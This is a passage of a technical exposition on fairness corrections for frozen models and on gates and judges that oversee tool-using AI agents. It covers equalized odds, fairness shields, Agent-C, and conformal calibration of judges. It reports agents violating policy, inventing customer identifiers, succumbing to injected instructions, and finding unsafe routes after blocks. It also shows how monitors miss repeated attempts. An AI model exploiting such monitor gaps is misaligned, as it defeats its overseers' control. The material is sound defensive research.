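The noisy correction removes about two thirds of each gap and loses less accuracy than the exact correction. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it is always at least as accurate as the exact correction under three conditions: all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, the labels are wrong at the same rate (at most one half) in each combination, and the model is better than chance in both groups. In their experiments, this usually held in other cases too, with occasional small exceptions.

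The first condition is the main concern. It is plausible if a lender infers race from surnames and predicts repayment from income. It is likely to fail if the lender infers race from the same address and spending data that the model uses, because an unusual applicant's data can then cause errors in both the inferred race and the prediction. Awasthi and colleagues give counterexamples in which the correction increases a gap after a moderate violation of the first condition or a minimal violation of the second. In tests on census income data, they put wrong group labels only on people whose outcomes the model had mispredicted, and the gaps grew sharply even at moderate noise levels.

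They also tried the method with a poor guess of the protected attribute. In survey data on 1,885 people, they predicted sex from two personality scores and got it wrong 40% of the time. They then used the predicted sex to correct a model that predicted drug use. For amphetamines, the gap between the sexes fell from 0.085 to 0.076 among users and from 0.106 to 0.065 among non-users. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 0.052 to 0.073, which they attribute to the small sample.

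### Using unreliable records at decision time

These guarantees no longer hold if the bank also applies the rule using the noisy group records, as it must if it never learns anyone's true group. If the recorded group determines each person's treatment under the rule in the example above, the true positive rate is 0.64 in both recorded groups, so the bank's own audit shows parity. In the true groups, the rates are 0.695 and 0.585, a gap of 11 percentage points.

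Mozannar and colleagues prove that if errors in the recorded groups are random, a rule that ignores the recorded group satisfies equalized odds across the recorded groups exactly when it does so across the true ones. Approximate parity across the recorded groups is less informative, because the errors mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. If two groups are equally large and 20% of each is recorded in the wrong group, a recorded gap of 0.12 corresponds to a true gap of 0.20.

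If the bank knows the error rate, it can undo the mixing. In the example, the recorded true positive rates of 0.76 and 0.64 give two equations in the unknown true rates x and y:

0.8 · x + 0.2 · y = 0.76

0.2 · x + 0.8 · y = 0.64.

The solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.6. Mozannar and colleagues use this idea to make the Hardt correction work when group records are wrong. Like Woodworth and colleagues, they train an approximately fair model and then correct it on fresh data. Their model ignores the group label, and their correction constrains the true groups' error rates, which they recover from the recorded groups' error rates. The final rule can use the recorded label and still satisfy equalized odds across the true groups, up to sampling error.

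The repair suits data that people have deliberately scrambled for privacy. In the scheme that Mozannar and colleagues study, each person reports their true group with a known probability and another group otherwise, so nobody can be sure that any one person's reported group is true. Undoing the mixing requires more data because it increases the sampling error of the gap. With two equally large groups, the error is multiplied by about 1.7 if 20% of labels are wrong and by 5 if 40% are. The repair is less suited to a bank that buys or infers its labels, because the bank seldom knows their error rate and the errors are rarely random.

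### Group-specific thresholds and the law

The law may prevent a bank from using even perfect records. American employment law is the clearest case. The U.S. Code (1995) lets employers act on the results of professionally developed ability tests, provided they do not use the tests to discriminate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, setting different cutoffs or otherwise changing the results because of a person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which public employment services ranked each applicant's test result against those of their own racial group.

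The Hardt correction does what this provision forbids, because its thresholds and coin tosses depend on the group. An employer might argue that a CV-ranking model is not a test, but relying on that distinction would be risky.

Lending falls under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination against applicants on the basis of race or sex. A higher cutoff for one group looks like a direct violation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact has weakened lenders' legal reasons to reduce disparities, but the risk of using group-specific thresholds remains.

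European data protection law places information about a person's race, religion or health in special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex is not one of these categories. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law that inserted a new Article 4a into the AI Act, and the changes took effect on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article allows providers of high-risk systems to exceptionally process special categories of data to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*.

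The permission applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would not do the job, and it requires limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, the provider must also record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The article's second paragraph extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the possible bias is likely to cause certain kinds of serious harm. A bank that has bought a frozen credit model could therefore qualify.

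Article 4a suits the calibration step well, because the bank collects data on race, sets the thresholds and then deletes the data. It suits the application of the rule less well, because the bank needs to know the race of every new applicant for as long as it uses the correction. It is debatable whether this counts as continuing to correct a bias. The article also covers only data processing. It does not authorise a lender to treat applicants differently because of their race, which European equality law restricts separately.

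### Correcting a closed language model

Xian and colleagues avoid the need for a group record at decision time by prompting the frozen model to predict the group. Their method turns a closed language model into a classifier with nearly equal error rates across groups, using only the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Earlier attempts put the fairness requirement in the prompt, such as "assign labels equally across groups", but the results were inconsistent, and a customer whose prompt failed could only try another.

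The method relies on the result that the best classifier under equalized odds depends on the input X only through Pr(A, Y | X), the joint probability of each combination of group A and outcome Y. If a language model can estimate these probabilities, the classifier needs no other information from the input.

For the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute, the procedure has three steps:

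1. Ask the model for the person's income bracket. Then ask for the person's sex twice, once on the supposition that the income is above $50,000 and once on the supposition that it is not.
2. Multiply the answers to get the joint probabilities. If the model gives a 40% chance of a high income, and a 30% chance that a high earner with these features is a woman, then the probability of a high-earning woman is 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.12.
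3. Adjust the four joint probabilities with logistic regression, so that they match labelled examples, and train a small fair classifier on the result.

The adjustment matters because a language model's raw probabilities may reflect a different population from the one at hand, and they change with the wording of the prompt. It also means the method still needs the true outcome and group for each training example, though new cases don't need a group record.

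When sex or religion is easy to infer from a text, Xian and colleagues simplify the first step by asking about the group and the outcome separately. Some interfaces return only the most likely options. GPT-4o's returned the top 20, so for a task with 28 occupations they gave each missing option a very low value. If an interface returns no probabilities, they suggest asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or asking the model to state its confidence. Repeated sampling would give a customer who receives only text a rough version of the score, but it would require many more queries.

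### How well the method worked

Xian and colleagues tested the closed model GPT-4o and three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B. For the final step, they compared LinearPost with two methods that build fairness into the small classifier's training. They removed the protected attribute from the tabular data. The last column of the table gives the equalized-odds gap of their most accurate classifier built from the language models, which shows how much there was to correct.

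| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2,000 | 0.083 |
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Race (five categories) | 10,000 | 0.315 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race (two categories) | 2,000 | 0.218 |
| BiasBios | Occupation (28 classes) | Sex | 20,000 | 0.490 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Religion mentioned (five, overlapping) | 20,000 | 0.007* |

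*For CivilComments, the figure is a weighted gap in false positive rates.

They scored each method by how much more accurate it was than always guessing the most common label, across a range of permitted gaps, with extra weight on small gaps. A score of 0 means no improvement on the constant guess, and 1 means perfect accuracy with no gap. The fair classifiers generally scored higher than a simple baseline that mixes the uncorrected classifier with the constant guess. The method worked with all four language models, and more capable models tended to score higher. All four are old as of late 2026, so current models would probably do better.

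In the main tests, Xian and colleagues also trained fair classifiers on the open-weight models' activations. These scored lower than classifiers trained on the models' answers, probably because there was too little training data. On Adult, the answers reduce to 4 numbers per person, whereas the smaller Llama model has 4,096 activations, more than the 2,000 training examples.

The ranking depended on the amount of data. On Adult, the answers worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, after which their performance levelled off. Classifiers trained on the 97 tabular features then did better, and with the most data the activations worked best. A few probabilities therefore omit information that the activations contain, and a customer with plenty of labelled data would do better with access to the activations than with the outputs alone.

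### Dependence on inferring the group

The correction generally depends on how well the language model can guess the protected attribute. When Xian and colleagues left out the questions about group membership and used only the predicted outcome, the results got worse in nearly all cases. The exceptions came from COMPAS, BiasBios and CivilComments, and the researchers offer two explanations for them.

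In COMPAS, the group questions could add little because the model was poor at guessing race. A classifier trained on its answers identified the defendant's race with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two groups) of 66%, where chance is 50%. In BiasBios, the person's sex could be identified from the occupation predictions alone with a balanced accuracy of 88%, and adding the group questions raised this to 99.6%.

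Guessing the group brings back only part of the problem of noisy labels, because the guess depends only on the case's features and the developer can check the finished classifier against true groups in held-out data. By Asiaee and Aryan's result, the classifier's error rates also stay the same if only the frequency of outcomes changes. But the method gives a strong guarantee only if the estimated joint probabilities are accurate, and Xian and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's estimates are unlikely to be optimal.

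The legal difficulty also remains. Two applicants with the same predicted income can get different decisions because the model assigns one of them a higher probability of being Black. A lender that may not set thresholds by recorded race would have trouble defending thresholds that depend on inferred race. In addition, if the provider trained its next model not to infer race, customers who switched to that model could lose much of the information the correction relies on.

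## Which safety constraints a gate can enforce exactly

Equalized odds constrains only averages, so a bank can satisfy it and still treat a particular applicant badly. Developers of AI agents (models that act through software tools) often need to ensure that some event never happens. For some events, a gate can guarantee this exactly, without calibration data or any knowledge of the model.

### Three kinds of constraint

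Take an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. A frozen language model proposes each action as a call to a tool, and a gate decides whether the call goes through. A run is the sequence of actions that take effect. The developer might want to impose any of these constraints:

- A constraint on a single run, such as "never transfer more than $1,000 to one recipient in a day".
- A constraint on a distribution, such as equalized odds between men and women in decisions on refund requests.
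- A constraint on information flow, such as "outputs reveal nothing about S", where S is a secret, for instance whether the bank is investigating the customer.

An auditor can check the transfer limit from the log of one run. Equalized odds constrains probabilities, so an auditor can't check it conclusively from a single log. A rule that approves 60% of the men who deserve a refund will still refuse ten such men in a row about once in 10,000 sequences of ten. Ten refusals in a row are therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that the system isn't following that rule.

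Checking information flow requires comparing runs. Suppose the assistant tells customers under investigation that the bank will reply on Monday and tells everyone else Tuesday. Each message is harmless on its own, so a gate can't detect the leak from one log. The message leaks S because it would have been different if S had been different. Security researchers use the term noninterference for the strict requirement that S have no effect on the messages. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) note that monitors can't generally enforce such policies, because checking them requires examining several runs.

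A developer can sometimes replace an information-flow constraint with a stricter constraint on single runs. For example, if the gate lets through only one fixed sentence about reply times, the wording can't depend on S, but the assistant also can't give any customer a more useful answer.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

A constraint on single runs is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. For example, once the assistant has sent $1,100 to someone with a $1,000 limit, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable.

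In 2000, Fred Schneider proved the basic result about which rules a monitor can enforce. As Khoury and Hallé summarise it, his monitor observes a program's actions as they occur, has no information about the program's future, and can only accept each action or stop the program. Such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties.

Enforcement here requires a monitor that is sound, meaning that no run breaks the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves acceptable runs alone. Without transparency the task would be trivial, because a monitor that stops every program immediately is sound for any rule that permits doing nothing.

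Some reasonable rules, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation," are not safety properties. This rule has no bad prefix, because a missing confirmation could always still arrive. Khoury and Hallé describe a stronger monitor, due to Ligatti and colleagues, that can enforce the rule by holding back each payment until the confirmation comes. But holding back an action works only if the program can continue as though the action had happened. A monitor can't hold back an email if the program needs the recipient's reply to continue, because the recipient can't reply until the email is sent.

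### Ray's theorem on gates for tool-using agents

Agents differ from the programs in Schneider's model in three ways. Their actions carry data such as names and amounts, many of those actions are irreversible, and a developer usually wants to block one bad call and let the agent continue. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce under these conditions.

Ray's gate sees the actions that have already taken effect and the action that the model now proposes. It can allow the proposal, block it or substitute another action. It also has a limited memory, made up of a few stored values and counters, and it may consult a fixed list of yes/no facts from outside, which Ray assumes are correct. The theorem covers any rule that at least one run satisfies. A deterministic gate can enforce such a rule soundly and transparently if and only if

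- the rule is a safety property, and
- the gate's memory and the outside facts are enough to tell whether a sequence of actions is still free of a bad prefix.

If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the run so far and blocks an action exactly when it would complete a bad prefix. The gate then prevents every violation of the rule and never blocks an action in an acceptable run.

For the converse, suppose that a rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run whose every finite prefix could still continue into a permitted run. A transparent gate has to allow each action in this run, because at that point it can't distinguish the run from a permitted one. It therefore allows the whole forbidden run, so it isn't sound.

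For example, under the payment and confirmation rule, a transparent gate must let the payment through because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the gate can't take the money back. Ray shows that neither substituting actions nor randomizing decisions lets a gate enforce rules that aren't safety properties. A developer can instead choose a related rule that is a safety property, such as "never make a second payment while one is unconfirmed", so that at most one payment can be left unconfirmed.

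### The email and payments assistant

Ray illustrates the theorem with an assistant that has to follow three policies:

1. It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
2. It never transfers more than a fixed cap to one recipient in a day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

To enforce the cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent Ann $700 today. If the model proposes another $400, the gate computes a total of $1,100 and blocks the transfer. The running total stays at $700 because no money was sent. If the model then proposes $300, the gate allows the transfer because the total is exactly $1,000. The gate must get the date from a trusted clock, since a false date would reset the total.

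Revocation is simpler. The gate stores one bit, sets it when the user revokes access, and from then on blocks every message.

The policy on personal data has the right form, because an email that breaks it is a definite bad event, but it fails the other condition. The gate can check whether the recipient is on the approved list, but it has no exact test for whether a text contains personal data. For example, "The tall man in flat 4 is back in hospital" identifies someone without naming them. If an infallible source told the gate whether each text contained personal data, Ray's theorem would apply and the gate would be exact. In practice the developer has to use a judge, which makes mistakes.

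The developer could instead enforce the rule "never email anyone who is not on the approved list". The gate can check this rule exactly, and no run that obeys it can break the original policy. But the gate would also block every harmless email to someone who is not on the list, so it is not transparent for the original policy.

An exact gate enforces the rule as written, which may be less than the developer intended. For example, a cap for each recipient doesn't stop the assistant from sending $1,000 each to 50 recipients. Mistakes in the rules can also be hard to find. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. An algorithm does exist for a restricted language whose counters only go up. That language can express the cap (given a trusted clock), the revocation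 rule and "authenticate before access".

### How the guarantee compares with equalized odds

The Hardt correction and an exact gate both work on a frozen model's outputs, but they guarantee different things.

| | Equalized-odds correction | Exact gate |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the constraint | Each group's error rates, averaged over a population | Every single run |
| Data needed | Labelled cases with outcome, group and model output | No calibration data, but a precise rule and correct values for everything the rule mentions |
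| After a change of inputs | Parity survives a change in repayment rates alone, and can fail after other changes | The rule holds for every sequence of proposals |
| Trivial solution | The same prediction for everyone | Blocking everything |

Both trivial solutions meet the constraint perfectly, so each method needs another way to rule them out. Hardt and colleagues use a loss function, and Ray requires transparency. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies checks on an agent's actions before they run, calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless". Its verifier for grep, a text-search program, confirms that grep exists on the machine, that the command parses, and that the installed version supports every option used. Because each check has a definite answer, the gate can apply them without a judge.

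The gate's guarantee is stronger because it holds for every sequence of proposals. Unusual user requests, or instructions an attacker hides in a web page, can change what the model proposes, but the gate still blocks every forbidden transfer.

For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's internal representations. Even if the activations encode a plan to empty the user's account, the plan can affect the run only through the model's proposals, and the proof covers all possible proposals. The developer can also replace the model without changing the gate.

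The equalized-odds correction also works without activations, but its probabilities are tuned to one model's error rates. In the two-group example, the rule kept a yes in group 0 with probability 5/7 and changed a no to a yes with probability 1/7, which moved the group's false and true positive rates from (0.1, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.6). Suppose the vendor improves the model's rates for group 0 to (0.05, 0.9) and leaves group 1 unchanged. The same rule now puts group 0 at about (0.17, 0.66), while group 1 is still at (0.2, 0.6). The improvement has broken parity, so the bank has to recalibrate the rule.

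The gate's guarantee holds only if every action with an outside effect passes through the gate and the model cannot alter the gate's counters, clock or list of recipients. The guarantee does not apply to an assistant that can run its own code and contact the bank directly.

### Fairness shields: parity as a constraint on one run

Parity is a constraint on a distribution, but a developer can turn it into a constraint on a single run by counting actual decisions. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, do this for demographic parity and equal opportunity. They fix a number of decisions T, called the horizon, and require that after T decisions

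| n_a1 / n_a − n_b1 / n_b | ≤ κ,

where n_a is the number of applicants from group a, n_a1 is the number of those whom the system approved, and κ is the permitted gap. The condition depends only on four counters, and a violation shows at decision T at the latest.

The fairness shield receives each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for overriding it, and then makes the final decision. Suppose the gap between the groups' approval rates must be at most κ = 0.2 after T = 10 applicants. After nine applicants, the bank has approved four of five women and two of four men. If the last applicant is a man, the shield must approve him, because that gives approval rates of 80% for women and 60% for men, while a refusal would leave men at 40%. If the last applicant is a woman, the shield must refuse her, because that gives 67% for women and 50% for men, while an approval would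 raise the women's rate to 83%.

To plan ahead, the shield works backwards from the end. It gives a final set of counters a cost of zero if the gap is within κ and an infinite cost otherwise. For earlier counters it computes

v(now) = Σ_x Pr(x) · min{ v(after keeping the recommendation), v(after overriding it) + c },

where x is the next applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost c of an override. If the tenth applicant is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and the model is equally likely to say yes or no to either, the shield has to override half of the time. The value after nine applicants is therefore c/2. At each earlier step the shield picks the decision with the lower expected cost. Because it tracks counters instead of whole histories, the computation grows polynomially with T, and for demographic parity over 100 decisions it took about one second.

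If the bank gets the probabilities Pr(x) wrong, the shield may override more decisions than necessary, but the final gap stays within κ. An error in the Hardt correction's calibration set, by contrast, affects parity.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on income, reoffending, credit and bank-marketing data, with five kinds of trained model. Without a shield, the models exceeded the permitted gap in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but with a shield they never exceeded it. Not all of the unshielded violations are evidence of a biased model, because gaps also arise by chance. If a rule approves each applicant with probability one half, and 50 men and 50 women apply, their approval rates will differ by more than 0.1 in about 27% of runs.

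At a permitted gap of 0.1, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9%, while enforcing equal opportunity reduced it by between about 2% and about 60%. A 60% loss would leave even a perfect classifier less accurate than a coin toss. Equal opportunity is also harder to apply because the shield needs each person's true outcome soon after the decision, which is rarely possible in lending.

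Fairness in each period does not guarantee fairness overall. Suppose a bank refuses every applicant in the first quarter, one woman and 49 men, and approves every applicant in the second, 49 women and one man. The gap in approval rates is zero in each quarter, but over both quarters the bank has approved 98% of the women and 2% of the men. Cano and colleagues therefore also built a shield that recomputes its plan each period from the totals so far. It stayed within the limit in all their ten-period simulations, but their proof requires enough people from each group, and only half of the equal-opportunity runs met that condition.

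A shield treats individuals somewhat arbitrarily. Two men with identical applications can get different decisions because different people applied before them, and the shield's overrides tend to become unavoidable near the end of the period. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) make the overrides random and gradual. The further the running average has drifted from its target, the more likely the shield is to flip a decision that would move the average further away.

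The main example is an advertising platform where two companies have bid equally, so each should get half of the slots. If the frozen model gives company A only 30% of them, the shield could flip a decision against A with probability 4(μ − 0.5)², where μ is A's share so far. This probability is 4% when A's share is 0.4 and 36% when it is 0.2. A's share then settles at about 0.36, so a platform that wants it to be at least 0.4 has to use a steeper function.

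The newer shields from Cano and colleagues keep the average within a chosen range with high probability and, unlike the earlier shields, also control the value it approaches in the long run. In exchange, they no longer guarantee that the average stays in range on every run. The main guarantees also assume that the model's decisions are independent and have a fixed probability, and they weaken if that probability changes. The original shields did not depend on a stable distribution, but making the overrides gentler brings back some of that dependence.

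### Agent-C: exact rules for customer-service agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a gate that enforces constraints exactly. Developers write rules about the order and content of tool calls. One rule for an online shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already looked up a customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and that customer owns the order.

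When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log and translates the log and the rules into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the log could satisfy the rules. If none could, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. Agent-C can return to an earlier point within the call if the model is open-weight, but has to request the whole call again if the model is closed. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read.

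Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the log compliant. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. For each business, they added 17 scenarios in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table gives percentages without and with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

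| Model and business | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 2.0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 13.7 → 0 |
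| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 | 5.9 → 0 |

The 100% figures were expected from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The completion figures are more informative, because a gate could easily have made the agents less useful. All six rose, probably because a model whose call fails the check can try again before anything irreversible happens. Agent-C did not outperform other guardrails in every test. With Qwen3-32B, an earlier rule-based system called AgentSpec completed 38.7% of the airline tasks, slightly more than Agent-C.

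Agent-C also accepts rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it". These rules are subject to the limit that Ray describes. Agent-C can refuse to mark a session as safely finished while the file is open, but it can't make the model close the file. If the model never does, the session ends in an error state. The proof that whole sessions comply covers only sessions that end safely.

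Some rules that look exact depend on the model to report accurately. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent before certain actions, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record that consent. The gate can verify that the agent called the tool, but not that the customer agreed, because that requires interpreting the conversation.

Someone also has to translate the written policy into formal rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy, an agent based on a small model scored the same as with hand-written rules. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The survey gives the lowest grade of certainty to the claim that such gates reach 100% compliance, because the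 claim rests on two studies of narrow domains.

### What blocking does to task completion

The same survey reports a much bleaker result from *The Verifier Tax* (2026) by Sah, Sah and colleagues, where blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and conclude that agents respond to a block by finding another unsafe route, but the study's data support a different reading.

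Sah and colleagues also used τ-bench, with two small open models. They compared an agent that acted freely with one whose proposals went to a verifier that knew the policy. These are the percentages of tasks that the agents completed, and that they completed without breaking a rule:

| Model and business | Completed, without → with verifier | Completed safely, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
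| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 → 23.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 → 21.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 → 25.3 | 0.7 → 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 → 5.5 | 2.6 → 2.9 |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier. Adding one didn't lower it in any of the four settings, so blocking did not cause the low figures. Blocking also didn't raise them much, and the agents with a verifier used at least twice as many tokens.

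The verifier was also far from an exact gate. It was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, and after three rejections in a row the system carried out the last rejected proposal anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier. Sah and colleagues describe the 94% figure in one place as a share of non-compliant actions and in another as a share of episodes, so its meaning is unclear. It can't mean that few violations got through, because nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks involved one.

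Most of the violations involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, found an account and continued. Sah and colleagues suggest rejecting any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. A gate can enforce this rule exactly by searching the log, and it would catch an error that their language-model verifier often missed.

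This also helps explain why two studies of the same benchmark found perfect compliance in one case and almost none in the other. The Agent-C rule for opening an order accepts any email address that belongs to the order's owner, so an agent that guessed the address correctly would comply. Sah and colleagues would count the guess as a violation. Differences in the models and gates also contribute to the gap.

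Blocking can still reduce completion, especially when the gate relies on a judge. In Kamath and colleagues' shop tests, a guardrail with a language model as its judge cut Qwen3-32B's completion rate from 25.5% to 9.6%. In one of Ray's experiments, a judge-based gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often keep repeating a blocked call when the gate only refuses it. Its gate also names a permitted next step. For example, if a company's travel policy requires an agent to check the distance before booking a train, the gate blocks any earlier booking and tells the agent to check the distance first. The gate also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and doesn't let it stop until it has met them or reached a limit on calls.

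Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in compliance with the rules in all five attempts. For GPT-5.4 mini, their gate raised this share from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on shop tasks. The gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the shop tasks was small, from 23% to 26%. The gate checks each call deterministically, but language models translated its rules from a written manual, and another language model extracted the facts it uses from free text. An error in the rules or the facts can make the gate allow a forbidden call or block a permitted one.

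## Gates that rely on a fallible judge

A gate has no exact test for whether an email contains personal data, or whether an answer would help someone make a chemical weapon. For rules that depend on such questions, the developer needs a judge, a classifier that reads each output and gives it a score s. A higher score means a violation is more likely, and the gate blocks the output if s reaches a threshold θ.

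### Misses and false blocks

Two rates describe the gate's mistakes:

- The miss rate, Pr(s < θ | violation), is the share of violating outputs that the gate lets through.
- The false-block rate, Pr(s ≥ θ | no violation), is the share of acceptable outputs that the gate stops.

The gate's false-block rate and miss rate correspond to the bank's error rates. If blocking counts as the positive decision, the false-block rate is the false positive rate, and one minus the miss rate is the true positive rate. The judge therefore has an ROC curve, and raising θ moves the gate along it towards more misses and fewer false blocks.

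Violations are usually rare, so even a low false-block rate can mean many false blocks. Suppose that a model produces a million outputs, of which 0.1% violate the rule, and that the gate has a miss rate of 2% and a false-block rate of 0.5%:

| | Violating | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 980 | 4,995 |
| Let through | 20 | 994,005 |

The gate handles 99.5% of outputs correctly, but about five in six of the outputs it blocks are acceptable. If violations of the same kind become ten times as common, both error rates stay the same, as a bank's do when only repayment rates change. But the gate then lets through 200 violations instead of 20.

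The miss rate also applies to each attempt separately. If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of H violating attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − miss rate)^H. At a miss rate of 2%, this is 33% for 20 attempts and 87% for 100.

### Why a wrapper cannot improve on the judge

Ray shows that adding steps around the judge, such as extra thresholds or a coin toss for borderline scores, cannot beat the best trade-off between the two errors available from the information those steps receive. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics.

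The best rule ranks scores by their likelihood ratio, which is how common a score is among violating outputs divided by how common it is among acceptable ones. The gate blocks the scores with the highest ratio first and works down until it reaches the miss rate it wants, if necessary with a coin toss at the last score. Suppose the judge in the example gives only three scores:

| Score | Violating outputs | Acceptable outputs | Likelihood ratio |
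|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 999 | 900 |
| Medium | 80 | 3,996 | 20 |
| Low | 20 | 994,005 | 0.02 |

Blocking outputs with high and medium scores gives the error rates above. To catch 10 of the remaining 20 violations, the gate would have to block half of the low-scoring outputs at random, including about 497,000 acceptable ones. If it compensated by letting some medium-scoring outputs through, allowing 10 more violations there would free only about 500 acceptable outputs. Every departure from the ranking similarly blocks more acceptable outputs than it frees for the same number of violations caught.

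Better information can improve the trade-off if the judge is able to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair were identical and followed the same instruction text, but one instruction came from the user and the other came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give orders. A judge that sees only the call can't do better than chance. When the judge also saw where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised call as riskier in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56% of pairs, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 50%.

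Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each have a miss rate of 2% and a false-block rate of 0.5%, and the gate blocks an output when either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, the miss rate falls to 0.04% and the false-block rate rises to about 1%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, neither rate changes.

The Neyman–Pearson result does not account for computing time, which sets a further limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can tell some harmful outputs from safe ones.

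### What conformal calibration certifies

The developer still has to choose a threshold without knowing the judge's true error rates. Conformal calibration does this with a set of n violating examples and a target miss rate τ. The developer scores the examples, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and computes

k = ⌊(n + 1) · τ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The threshold θ is the k-th lowest score.

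For a 5% target and 99 examples, k is 5, so the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example. If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with them. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five places, which happens with 5% probability.

With 18 examples, (n + 1) · τ is 0.95 and k is 0, so no score is low enough to guarantee the target and the gate has to block everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 examples, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999.

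The 5% figure is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 examples and a continuous score, the gate's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points and exceeds 5% in about 44% of cases. The parity certificates for banks instead limited the chance of drawing an unlucky sample. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% would have to set the threshold at the second-lowest of the 99 scores, which blocks more of the acceptable outputs.

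The certificate holds however poor the judge is, because the ranking argument does not depend on the judge's accuracy. Even random scores would satisfy the certificate, but with a false-block rate of about 95%. A better judge makes the gate more useful. In Ray's tests on only 60 tool calls, the average false-block rate at a 10% target was 3% with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 58% with a 3-billion-parameter judge. With a 0.5-billion-parameter judge, the gate had to block everything.

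Ray also compared 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. AgentDojo supplied only 35 violating instructions, and Ray calibrated on half of them at a time. At a 5% target, all 23 gates blocked everything. At 10%, the gate based on Google's Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions, so its miss rate alone would be misleading.

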